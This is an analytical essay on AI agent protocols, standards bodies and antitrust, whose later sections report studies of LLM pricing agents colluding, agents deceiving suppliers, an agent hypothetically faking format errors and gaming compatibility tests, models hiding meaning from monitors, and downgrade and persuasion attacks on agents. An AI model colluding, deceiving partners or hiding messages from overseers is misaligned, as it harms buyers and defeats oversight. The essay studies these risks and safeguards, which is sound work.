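*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists about ten agent protocols, three of which share the initials ACP. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were engaged in a "land grab". The list makes the protocols look more divided than they are, because many of them do different jobs. One ACP connects coding agents to code editors, while another, from OpenAI and Stripe, handles purchases.

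Protocols for discovery are more likely to cause a fight. Agentic Resource Discovery, by authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, appeared in the summer of 2026. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can also influence which services they find easily. A company that cares little about message formats may care a lot about whether its own service comes up first. Krasner describes this kind of conflict over shares.

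Advertising has already split between two rival standards for agents that buy and sell advertisements, so buyers have to choose between two sets of software (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*). The trade body IAB Tech Lab has built reference agents that use MCP for most exchanges and A2A for conversational queries. Evidently, common message formats don't prevent an industry from splitting over the terms of its deals.

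Such splits can last. Farrell and Klemperer recount that incompatible fax systems held back the technology for over a century after its invention in 1843, until the makers agreed on a standard in the late 1970s. American radio stations were slow to adopt AM stereo because several comparable standards competed. The stations avoided coordinating openly for fear of competition law, and the regulator didn't choose a standard for them. A third party can sometimes end the deadlock. When two equally good standards for 56K modems divided the market, the ITU issued a third, and the industry adopted it.

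A neutral owner may help too. In August A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also houses MCP. A developer that adopts a rival's protocol has reason to fear that the rival will change it or charge for it once switching is expensive. That fear is smaller when the rival gives up sole control, but the companies that built their products on the protocol first still have an advantage.

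### Where the precedents fail

A telegraph set could use only the code its operator knew, and a modem could use only the methods its maker had built in. An AI agent may be able to translate between two formats. This changes the standards game, because developers who choose different standards may still benefit. *One Agent, Every Channel* (Smith, 2026) describes an early step in this direction, a Microsoft layer that lets developers build an agent once and connect it through both A2A and MCP. People wrote that layer, but agents could increasingly write such connections themselves.

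Suppose each developer earns the amount in the left-hand column when Oak and Reed agents must communicate through a translator. The other columns show what happens if the developers choose at the same time.

| Value of a translated exchange to each | Chance that they choose different protocols | Each developer expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 62.5% | 1.88 |
| 2.2 | 100% | 2.2 |

Translation between protocols makes a split less harmful but more likely. Once a translated exchange is worth more than the 2 points from adopting the other side's protocol, both developers keep their own for good. They then earn 4.4 points between them, compared with 5 under a common standard. Good translators could therefore leave agents with many protocols that work together tolerably, and nobody would have much reason to agree on a common one.

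Translation may not fully replace a common standard. Telegraph operators at the borders were intelligent translators, yet twenty states still decided that a common code was worth months of negotiation. A translator also can't supply information the original lacks. If Oak distinguishes a promise from a forecast and Reed doesn't, an agent converting Reed into Oak has to guess which one was meant. And when a translator rewrites Alder's digitally signed request, the signature no longer matches, so Brook must either trust the translator or check the original.

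Agents can also rewrite the protocols. The agents in the Agora demonstration agreed on their own formats and cut their costs to about a fifth. If agents can write and test new adapters cheaply, switching costs fall, and an early lead protects a standard less than it protected TCP/IP. But two agents that keep improving a private format may make it unusable for any third company, and a network of such pairs could be efficient for its members while shutting out newcomers.

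The third difference is that AI agents can act strategically. Companies and governments have always schemed over standards, but equipment such as modems did not fake misunderstandings to help its owner. Brook's agent might falsely report a format error at half past one in the morning to put pressure on Alder, whose forecast can't wait. Developers have traditionally checked compatibility by running a fixed set of test messages before release. An agent could pass all of these tests and still deliberately misread a live request when doing so helps its owner, so Alder would need test requests that Brook's agent can't tell from real ones.

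## How standards bodies make decisions

Suppose Alder and Brook write an A2A extension that marks every message about machines as a forecast, an offer or a promise. It works well on their cluster, but other companies' agents have no reason to support it. Alder and Brook therefore want a standards body, an organisation that writes, approves and maintains standards, to adopt the extension. They could try four quite different bodies:

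| | ITU | ISO | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it is** | A treaty organisation of 194 states | A federation of national standards bodies, one per country | An open forum of engineers | An industry foundation with paying members |
| **Who may propose** | Governments and member companies | Mainly national bodies | Anyone | Anyone with a suitable project |
| **Who decides** | Members, with governments having the last word | National bodies, by vote | Chairs who judge consensus, then a steering group | A committee of eight companies, then a board |
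| **Who pays** | States and member companies | National bodies and buyers of the standards | Sponsors, the Internet Society and people who attend meetings | Member companies |
| **Who is mostly absent** | People whose governments don't speak for them | Countries with no experts to spare | People whose employers won't pay for their time | Consumers, and public bodies with a vote |

### Treaties, national votes and rough consensus

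At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a member company can submit the extension to a study group, a committee for one technical area. A company outside the ITU can ask its government to submit it. When the study group considers a routine technical text ready, members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantive objection, the text becomes an ITU Recommendation, which is voluntary unless a national law makes it mandatory.

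Texts that affect policy or regulation take longer. A rule on when an agent's promise legally binds its principal would probably be one. The ITU consults its member states on such a text over several months, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree before it can go to a decision. At the final meeting, the text passes only if no state present opposes it, so one government can stop the extension. Alder and Brook can only argue for it.

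At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the two companies would first have to persuade a national body to propose the work. Experts from several countries would then write a draft, and the national bodies would vote on it. The draft would pass if at least two thirds of the committee's participating members that voted supported it and no more than a quarter of all votes were against. Microsoft's file format for Office documents failed both tests in 2007, with 53 per cent support among participating members and 26 per cent of all votes against. After revisions it passed in 2008, with 75 per cent support and 14 per cent against.

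Because each country has one vote, a dispute over a standard can turn into a contest for control of national committees. More than twenty companies joined the Swedish committee shortly before its 2007 vote on the Office format. The Swedish body later annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no members and avoids voting. Anyone can post a draft, and a working group may decide to adopt it. The group's chairs then judge whether it has reached "rough consensus", which means the group has considered every serious objection, even if some objectors remain unhappy. Suppose a hundred engineers like the promise extension, but one points out that it has no field for a deadline, so nobody could tell that a promise had been broken. The chairs should hold the draft until someone answers her objection. If twenty engineers just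 want to rename a field, the draft can go ahead even if they still disagree.

After the working group finishes, the whole IETF can comment. A steering group of senior engineers then reviews the text, and any one of them can hold it up until its writers resolve a stated problem. Participants can appeal against decisions at each level. Alder and Brook can take part in all of this for free if they work by email, but the process favours companies that can let an engineer spend a year or two on a single document.

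### How A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation

Alder and Brook's extension builds on A2A, so it fits most naturally in the project that maintains A2A. Google gave up sole control of A2A in 2025 by donating the protocol to the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. On 17 August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation announced that it would take over A2A. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes this as a move from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio to its foundation for AI agents.

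An applicant submits a project to the Agentic AI Foundation through a public form and presents it to the foundation's Technical Committee. The applicant doesn't have to be a member of the foundation. The project needs approval from a majority of all the committee's members, then final approval from the Governing Board.

In July the committee had eight members, one each from Anthropic, Microsoft, Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and Amazon Web Services, so A2A needed five votes. Anthropic's representative was the chair and Microsoft's was the co-chair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* lists the eight companies on a separate committee that runs A2A. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have seats on both committees, so if all three supported the application, it needed only two more votes.

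The foundation admitted A2A at its "Growth" stage, which at the time required successful, wide-scale use in production. The evidence included Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, which uses A2A to hand long tasks to agents inside other apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, writes in *Catch Them Early* that A2A comfortably met that requirement.

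#### What "neutral" means here

Joining the foundation doesn't give its board control over what an A2A message contains. Model Context Protocol (2025) explains that when MCP joined, the board was responsible for strategic investments, budgets, recruitment and new projects, while each project kept full autonomy over its technical direction. The charter of the OpenInfra Foundation, a sister fund at the Linux Foundation, divides power in the same way and gives each technical project its own charter.

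| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How to spend the foundation's money | The Governing Board |
| Which projects to admit | The Technical Committee, then the Governing Board |
| What an A2A message contains | A2A's steering committee |
| What an MCP message contains | MCP's maintainers |

Alder and Brook therefore have to persuade A2A's steering committee. They would publish the extension as an experiment, show that others want it, and name people who will maintain it. According to A2A Protocol, the committee can then make the extension official if at least half of its voting members attend and a majority of those present agree. If the committee has eight voting members, four are enough to hold the vote, and three of those four can approve the extension.

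Seven of the eight seats on A2A's steering committee belong to the companies that founded the project at the Linux Foundation. The eighth belongs to IBM, which merged its own rival protocol into A2A in August 2025. MCP's positions, by contrast, belong to individuals, according to Model Context Protocol. No company has a reserved seat, and a few "lead maintainers" have the final say. An engineer who changes employers can therefore keep her position, but her employer may still influence her decisions.

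"Neutral" therefore means that no single company can change A2A to suit itself, though some members have more say than others. The foundation's eight Platinum members each pay $350,000 in dues and have a guaranteed board seat, and no more Platinum places are available. Gold members pay $200,000 and can stand for election to a shared seat. A company with fewer than 100 employees can join for $10,000, which includes the required Linux Foundation membership, while universities, non-profits and government bodies join free but have no vote, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

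Cornejo's *Re* (2025), a message to a mailing list about agents on the web, quotes Melvin Carvalho's remark that the Agentic AI Foundation "looks like a pay for access model". This fairly describes the board and the Technical Committee. Only three of the 57 members that joined in the quarter before August 2026 were at Gold level (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). But Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for Amazon, notes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that anyone may watch the Technical Committee's meetings and that members at every level may join its working groups. The foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* describes the working groups as the place "where priorities actually get set".

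In September the foundation added a "Sandbox" stage for younger projects. A project needs working code, an active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a credible case that it should exist. It then has twelve months to apply for Growth, which requires use by two unaffiliated organisations and code from at least two. Surtani argues that shared governance is easy to set up early but causes fights if it is set up later. This fits Farrell and Simcoe's finding that agreement takes longer once participants have more to lose. Agreements about promises or bargaining might therefore be easiest to reach now, while few companies sell products that depend on a particular rule.

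### Why a published text isn't enough

Suppose the committee approves the extension and a hundred companies write software for it. Some of that software will fail to work together even if every company tries to follow the text. For example, A2A makes detecting duplicate messages optional, so Alder's software might rely on it while Brook's omits it, and both products would still comply with the standard.

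A conformance test sends one product valid and invalid messages and compares its answers with those the standard requires. An interoperability test connects two separately written products and checks whether they can finish a task together. Alder and Brook's products would pass a conformance test, but an interoperability test might expose their different assumptions about duplicates. The IETF's rule that separately written programs must work together calls for an interoperability test.

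Optional features make testing much harder. Ten optional features allow 1,024 combinations, which form over half a million possible pairs. An industry can reduce these numbers by agreeing on a profile, a shorter list of features that everyone must support. A profile for computing clusters might require duplicate detection.

Tests also affect competition. An April version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* offered Gold members early access to conformance programmes. A company that sees the tests before its rivals can fix its product first, so the tests' publication date matters as well as their content. Tests that check messages cannot show that an agent will keep a promise.

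#### New versions

Standards change after approval. If 20 companies use the extension and ten of them switch to an incompatible new version, only 90 of the 190 possible pairs of companies can still communicate. All 190 can if the ten also keep supporting the old version, but they then have to maintain and secure two sets of code.

Someone must decide how long the old version of a standard lasts. ISO's members review each standard at least every five years. The IETF never edits a published specification but issues a new document to replace it, so developers can always tell which text they followed. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) use written "Specification Enhancement Proposals", introduced because people couldn't see how decisions were made or where to take disputes. Faster change suits a young technology, but a hospital or a small supplier may need a year to make software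 changes that a large developer can make in a week.

#### Patents

A company could also help write a standard, wait until everyone has adopted it, and then reveal a patent on part of it. Suppose two designs for the promise field are equally good and free. After Brook has spent $20,000 on one, someone with a patent on that design could demand nearly $20,000 before Brook would prefer to switch. This is the hold-up problem again, and Brook is in the same position as the seller who has already adapted its product.

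The ITU and ISO ask patent holders to choose between licensing for free, licensing on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and refusing. If a holder refuses, the standard has to avoid the patented method. The IETF requires participants to disclose patents they know of but doesn't force them to license those patents. A2A uses the Apache 2.0 licence, under which each contributor grants a free licence to any of its patents that its own contribution would infringe. The licence doesn't bind companies that never contributed, so Alder and Brook could still face a claim from one of them.

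### Choosing a friendly forum

A company that expects to lose in one standards body can take its proposal to another. Microsoft first took its Office format to Ecma International, an industry association, which approved it in 2006. Ecma then submitted the finished text to ISO through a fast-track procedure, although a rival format was already an ISO standard.

Economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this choice in 2006. A friendly forum is more likely to approve a proposal, but its approval persuades fewer users. Suppose the friendly forum approves 90 per cent of proposals and a strict one approves 50 per cent. If 30 per cent of companies would adopt a standard approved by the friendly forum and 80 per cent would adopt one approved by the strict forum, the expected reach is 27 per cent at the friendly forum and 40 per cent at the strict one. Alder and Brook, whom few people know,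 should therefore choose the strict forum. A famous developer might persuade 70 per cent of companies even with the friendly forum's approval, which gives an expected reach of 63 per cent, so it has much less reason to choose the strict one.

A possible example appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the software company Notion published a joint letter under the name Interoperable Context. iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable* reported that they had formed a consortium. The companies want people to be able to move their documents, instructions and skills between agents. They also accept that platforms may keep conversation histories, memories and personalisation private (Interoperable Context, 2026).

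OpenAI and Microsoft already have Platinum seats at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *Projects* shows that it hosts three of the four standards the letter proposes to build on: MCP, AGENTS.md and Agent Skills. Anthropic and Google also have Platinum seats but aren't among the new group's four collaborators. The new group could agree on a text without Anthropic and Google, then bring it to the foundation with large companies already behind it.

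That is an inference, because the four companies give no reason for working separately. A small group may simply draft faster, and the companies have invited others to join and promised to adopt existing standards where they can. But the letter contains no voting rules, and the choice of members could affect the result. A user's accumulated memories may be the main obstacle to switching agents, and a body that included consumer groups or smaller rivals might have wanted those memories to be portable too.

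### When rivals may write rules together

Standards bodies bring competitors together to agree on how their products will work, which would normally raise concerns under competition law. American courts condemn price-fixing between rivals regardless of any benefits, but for most technical standards they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, standard-setting is normally lawful if any competitor can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everybody can use it on fair terms. Missing one of these conditions doesn't by itself make an agreement unlawful. A2A is free and voluntary, but a regulator might look more closely at its fixed company seats.

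Companies can also break the law by abusing a standards body's procedures. In the early 1980s, an American fire-safety association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. A steel-pipe maker and others in the industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at a meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to shield the steel company from antitrust liability, even though the steel makers had argued that burning plastic gives off dangerous fumes.

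If AI laboratories cooperate on safety by sharing test methods or incident reports, they are doing something close to ordinary standard-setting. An agreement to delay a dangerous model carries more antitrust risk, because it limits what customers can buy. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

The case for protecting safety agreements between laboratories from antitrust claims is that a laboratory that adds a costly safeguard alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Each laboratory then has a reason to leave the safeguard out, even though a joint rule could make all of them better off. Private plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can claim three times their losses, so cautious lawyers may advise against cooperation that a court would have allowed. The case against protection is that large developers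 could agree on "safety" rules that only they can afford, or use the meetings to discuss prices.

A narrow antitrust exemption seems better than a general one. A 2015 American law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats but kept price-fixing illegal. A similar law could cover incident reports, shared tests and minimum safeguards, if the laboratories publish what they agree and let smaller developers take part. A joint delay affects the public much more, so a government should approve it beforehand and set an end date.

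### Could these bodies standardise promises and bargains?

These bodies could readily define a format for promises, for example by turning Singh's four-part commitment into an A2A extension or an IETF specification. The IETF already has a group working on a standard way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, points out that this group doesn't try to enforce those preferences or determine whether an AI system respected them. A standard for promises would have the same limit. None of the four bodies could deduct 2 points from Brook for breaking a promise, so the companies would still need a deposit, a contract or a court.

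A bargaining rule would be harder to agree on, because Brook does better under the Nash solution and Alder does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky. At the ITU, a government that expected its companies to lose could block either rule. At ISO, it could try to gather a quarter of the votes against the rule. At the IETF, engineers couldn't settle a preference for the other rule by fixing a technical flaw. Even if A2A's committee chose a rule, developers that did badly under it could leave it out of their agents.

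States sometimes agree on how to divide a resource. At ITU conferences, they revise a treaty on which services may use which radio frequencies, and each government enforces it at home. States have a reason to comply, because one that ignores the treaty suffers interference along with its neighbours. A developer with a strong negotiating agent may have no such reason to accept a common rule, since it may do well without one.

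A more modest standard could define several rules precisely without choosing between them. International traders do this with Incoterms, a set of standard delivery terms that the International Chamber of Commerce defines without saying which is fair. A three-letter code in the contract settles who pays for transport and who bears the loss if a ship sinks. An A2A extension could likewise give each bargaining rule a name, a formula and test cases, and let agents list the rules they accept. Alder's and Brook's agents would then discover at nine in the evening, instead of at midnight, that they disagreed about whether to use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

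Leaving the choice to each pair would also reduce the legal risk. If competing cloud companies agreed that all their agents would use one formula to set prices for customers, a court could well treat the agreement as price-fixing, even if a standards body had published the formula.

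## Collusion, attack and exclusion through shared protocols

A pricing formula that suits every cloud company can still hurt their customers, and the same is true of other mechanisms that help agents cooperate. Suppose Alder and Brook start selling spare machine-hours to outsiders. Each night, each company's agent can keep to an agreed high price or undercut it. The companies face the same payoffs as in the padding game, but now buyers pay more when the agents keep to the high price.

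Whatever helps the agents keep a promise not to pad will therefore also help them keep a promise not to undercut. Lasting identities let Alder's agent recognise a partner that broke the last price agreement. A shared log shows who sold at what price, and the firm that holds the deposits can fine undercutting as easily as padding. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that help human cartels last: there are few parties, they deal with each other repeatedly, they can see what the others do, they can punish cheats, and outsiders monitor them poorly. A well-run cluster meets all of these conditions except the last.

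### Agents that collude without instructions

Economists first found this behaviour in much simpler software. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, set prices in a simulated market. The programs came to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. They also punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites evidence that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

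*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) ran the experiment with GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Two agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They could see each other's past prices but could not talk, and nobody told them to cooperate. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reports that prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts tested, with 21 runs each. Prices were lower under the prompt that mentioned how undercutting can increase sales. When the researchers rewound finished runs and added worries about a price war to an agent's notes, the agent charged more.

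Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the more collusive prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent under the other.

Competitors in a market may well use models from different developers. Lee therefore put four firms in one market and ran them on cheap models with little or no reasoning: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek model. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and a price of 2.05 would have maximised the firms' joint profit. Each firm earned 0.08 a period at the competitive price and 0.20 at 2.05, but a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 earned 0.34. The agents saw prices from the last 20 periods and could not communicate.

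The table covers the last 50 of 200 periods, averaged over 20 runs. A collusive gain of 0 per cent means the firms earned only the competitive profit, and 100 per cent means they earned as much as a monopolist.

| Firms in the market | Average price | Collusive gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
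| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT firms earned so little because they charged too much and lost customers, so their buyers were worse off than under a well-run cartel. Four of the Gemini runs also combined high prices with low profits. All the firms in those runs stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, yet they described the result in their notes as stable cooperation.

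Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The collusive gain averaged 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. The market with one firm of each kind looked much more competitive, but this result was not significant either after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons. Within mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high, while Claude and DeepSeek priced a few cents lower and earned more, so a regulator that fined only the firm that led prices up would miss the firms that gained most.

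*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found collusion easier to disrupt. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and the "patient" ones had instructions to value future profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
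| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Both experiments show that collusion can survive when sellers use different models. Differences in goals or information weakened it more. But no number of sellers is safe for every model, since Lee's four Claude firms came close to a monopoly and a group of four agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment did not.

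#### When the agents can talk

Agents have made explicit price agreements in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which they run vending machines for a year. In the competitive version, they can email their rivals. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

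These cartels could be short-lived. In a July test, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that the agents bought for $1.50. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion among those three newer models, although all three deceived their suppliers. They played only four games against each other, so this is weak evidence that newer models have stopped colluding.

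### Shared flaws and weaker formats

A common protocol also gives attackers a larger target. *AgentRFC* (2026) counts more than 97 million monthly downloads of software toolkits for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. This overstates the number of users, because automated systems download the same toolkit repeatedly, but it suggests how far a flaw could spread. Brook can fix a flaw in its own code without anyone else's help, but a flaw in the protocol's rules affects every product that follows them, and fixing it may cut off products that still use the old rules.

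*A2ABreak* (2026) examines version 1.0 of A2A for attacks that could succeed even if everyone obeyed the specification. A2A hides each agent's inner workings from its partners, so Alder's agent can't check what Brook's agent does with the data and credentials it receives. *AgentRFC* notes that signing agent cards is optional, so an agent could follow every rule and still accept an altered card. More generally, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, argue that each new interface that extends what an agent can do also gives attackers another way in.

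Attackers can also exploit old versions. Suppose both agents support a new format with signed requests and an older one without signatures. An attacker poses as Brook's agent and claims to support only the old format. Alder's agent needs the machines, so it agrees, and then it can't tell a forged message from a real one. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) finds openings for it in several protocols. MCP doesn't require users to commit to one version of a server, the Agent Network Protocol leaves version checks optional, and Agora's agents can accept earlier formats.

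An agent that runs on a language model may also be open to persuasion. If a message explains that signatures are "down for maintenance tonight", ordinary software will still reject the unsigned request, but a model trying to finish its task might make an exception. Alder can prevent this by having ordinary software enforce a minimum protocol version before the model sees anything, but then its agent can no longer deal with honest partners that haven't upgraded.

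Private protocols avoid a single point of failure, but fewer people check them. Suppose 100 companies share a standard that many experts have examined, and attackers have a 2 per cent chance each year of finding a serious flaw in it. If each company instead wrote its own protocol, with little outside review, the chance might be 10 per cent for each one. Attackers would break into an average of ten companies a year under private protocols and two under the shared standard. But under the shared standard, most years would pass without a break-in, and in about one year in 50 all 100 companies would be exposed at once.

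Attackers also have more reason to study a shared standard, because one flaw could let them into 100 systems. If their extra effort raised the chance of a flaw from 2 to 10 per cent, the shared standard would no longer be safer on average, and the systems could still all fail at once. That risk matters most for services that back each other up, such as neighbouring hospitals.

The history of web encryption supports using a shared standard that people keep examining and repairing. In 2014 researchers showed that attackers could force browsers back to an encryption format from 1996, and browser makers then dropped it. The 2018 version of the standard, TLS 1.3, added a signal that helps a browser detect such tampering. Researchers had tested drafts of TLS 1.3 with formal proofs before it was published. Few companies could give a private protocol that much scrutiny. Separately written versions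 of the software would also limit the damage from coding errors, though not from errors in the standard itself.

### Can people keep a place in the bargain?

Collusion and attacks harm people by breaking or abusing rules, but people might also lose out under rules that every AI system obeys. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, is optimistic about this risk. It argues that civilisation already lets people with very different goals cooperate through voluntary exchange, without first agreeing on values, and that AI systems could join on the same terms. In its view, each party has an interest in upholding the rules as long as none is large enough to overpower the rest, so people wouldn't have to settle in advance what every AI system should want.

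The chapter also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything. Suppose an AI system takes a minute to write a report or check a sample, while a person takes an hour to write one report or check two samples. If she checks two samples for the AI system in exchange for a report and a half, she gets half a report more than she could have written in that hour. The AI system spends a minute and a half writing, half a minute less than it would have spent checking the samples itself.

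Critics answer that voluntary exchange has been good for people but not for orangutans. People made bargains with one another about the forest, and orangutans were excluded from those bargains rather than cheated in them. Orangutans have skills that people lack, but those skills have little use in the human economy.

The sample-checking example shows how this could happen to people. The AI system saves two minutes and must give the person at least one report for her to benefit from the trade, so it can gain at most one minute. If explaining the task and checking her work takes longer than that, no trade benefits both. Comparative advantage also does not determine who owns the land and electricity she needs to live. People can also misjudge offers, and a system that understood their weaknesses could propose deals they would accept and later regret. Screening out those deals would require knowing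 what is good for people, which is much of the problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

Foresight replies that orangutans never had a chance to set the terms, while people can build protections before AI systems become more powerful. This difference is important, but the protections will last only if the stronger parties continue to respect them, and Foresight relies on competition among many AI systems to ensure that.

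#### Wei Dai's argument about cheap coordination

In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai gave a reason to doubt that many AI systems would keep one another in check. People who agree to work together still have separate interests, so they pay managers, lawyers and courts to keep them to the agreement. Two AI systems might instead merge by jointly building a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals and giving it their resources. In the padding game, a successor that weighted Alder and Brook equally would choose (2,2), because no other outcome gives a higher total, and neither original agent would be left to break the agreement. If AI systems could merge this way and people couldn't, people might in effect face a single party even in a world with thousands of AI systems.

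*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) similarly claims that AI agents can read an entire price history in milliseconds and punish cheats with "perfect commitment". Current agents fall well short. Sol broke its own price agreement by a cent. In Lee's markets, once prices had mostly settled, Gemini cut its price after only 22 per cent of new undercuts by a rival, and Claude after 18 per cent. But neither experiment gave the agents a way to bind themselves, so the results are better evidence about today's models than about Wei Dai's prediction.

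Merging also brings back the bargaining problem, because the parties must agree on how much weight the successor gives to each one's goals. Brook can use only 10 of the 20 spare hours. A successor that gives Alder's points slightly more weight will assign all 20 hours to Alder, while one that slightly favours Brook will assign 10 to each. The agents would therefore argue about the weights as hard as they would have argued about the hours. They would also need to verify that the successor had the agreed goals, which nobody can do for today's neural networks.

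For now, the agents don't own the machines either. Alder's agent can't hand over the company's resources without Alder's consent, and a law could forbid it from trying. People can also use AI to coordinate with each other. Foresight imagines assistants that search for partners and negotiate while their owners sleep. This would narrow the gap if the assistants were loyal, although people would still need time to decide what they wanted.

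These objections make a complete merger look unlikely soon, but they are weaker against the worry about exclusion. AI systems can leave people out without merging if dealing with a person takes even slightly more time than the deal is worth.

### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to require agents to write messages that people can read. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, an experiment described in a forum post, all the models tested used a message channel to agree on price floors in eight-round auctions. Anyone who read those messages could have caught them, but Lee's agents sent no messages, so there would have been nothing to read. Agents can also hide their meaning in readable messages. Foresight describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which a model had bad inside news about Microsoft. It was not allowed to reveal the news but could discuss the weather.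 It wrote about clouds on the horizon, and another model correctly took this as a warning about the company.

Reading the agents' private notes only sometimes helps detect collusion. Fable 5 wrote openly about it, but searching for the word in Lee's experiment would have misled a regulator. DeepSeek's notes used "collusion" or a related word in 34 per cent of cases and GPT's in 0.1 per cent, yet the four GPT firms charged far more than the four DeepSeek firms. Lee and Park (2026) studied nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that monitoring their written reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself.

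Readable messages also cost more to process than compact formats like those in the Agora demonstration. Alder and Brook could keep most of the saving by using a compact format and publishing a description of it so outsiders could translate the messages.

#### Opening the logs

Logs can reveal collusion that leaves no trace in messages, but they can also help competitors collude if competitors can read them. If Alder's agent can see every price Brook charges, it can spot undercutting at once. Idowu and colleagues describe how European shipping companies used to announce price rises that they weren't obliged to carry out. In 2016 the European Commission had them stop, because the announcements let them signal their plans to each other. A regulator or a buyers' representative should therefore see the prices before competitors do, and competitors may not need to see them at all.

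Keeping logs takes storage and staff time, and a log of requests can reveal a company's plans. To detect collusion, an outsider also needs to know what prices would be under competition. Two agents may charge the same price because they learned from similar data, and a regulator that punished every matching price would discourage harmless cooperation too.

Someone also has to act on what the logs show. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level under the more collusive prompt, and adding an active new seller lowered prices even more. In *Institutional AI*, fines also worked better than a written ban. These remedies leave agents free to cooperate on other matters, but they were tested in simulations, where the regulator knows the competitive price exactly.

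#### Limiting what agents learn

Hiding information from pricing agents can make collusion harder. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every period and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing only at intervals, moved towards competitive prices. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from hiding information. Limiting only one side may not be enough, because in some markets that mixed the two designs, one agent set a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less, which kept both prices above cost.

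This safeguard can also undermine useful cooperation. Suppose an agent can cheat for *k* nights before its partner finds out, after which both cheat forever. The cheat gets 3 points a night before discovery and 1 a night afterwards, so keeping the agreement is the better choice only if δ^*k* ≥ 1/2, where δ is the chance of another night. With δ at 80 per cent, a price agreement and a promise not to pad both survive a delay of three nights but not four. If Alder and Brook hide the usage log for four nights to prevent price-fixing, they also make padding worthwhile.

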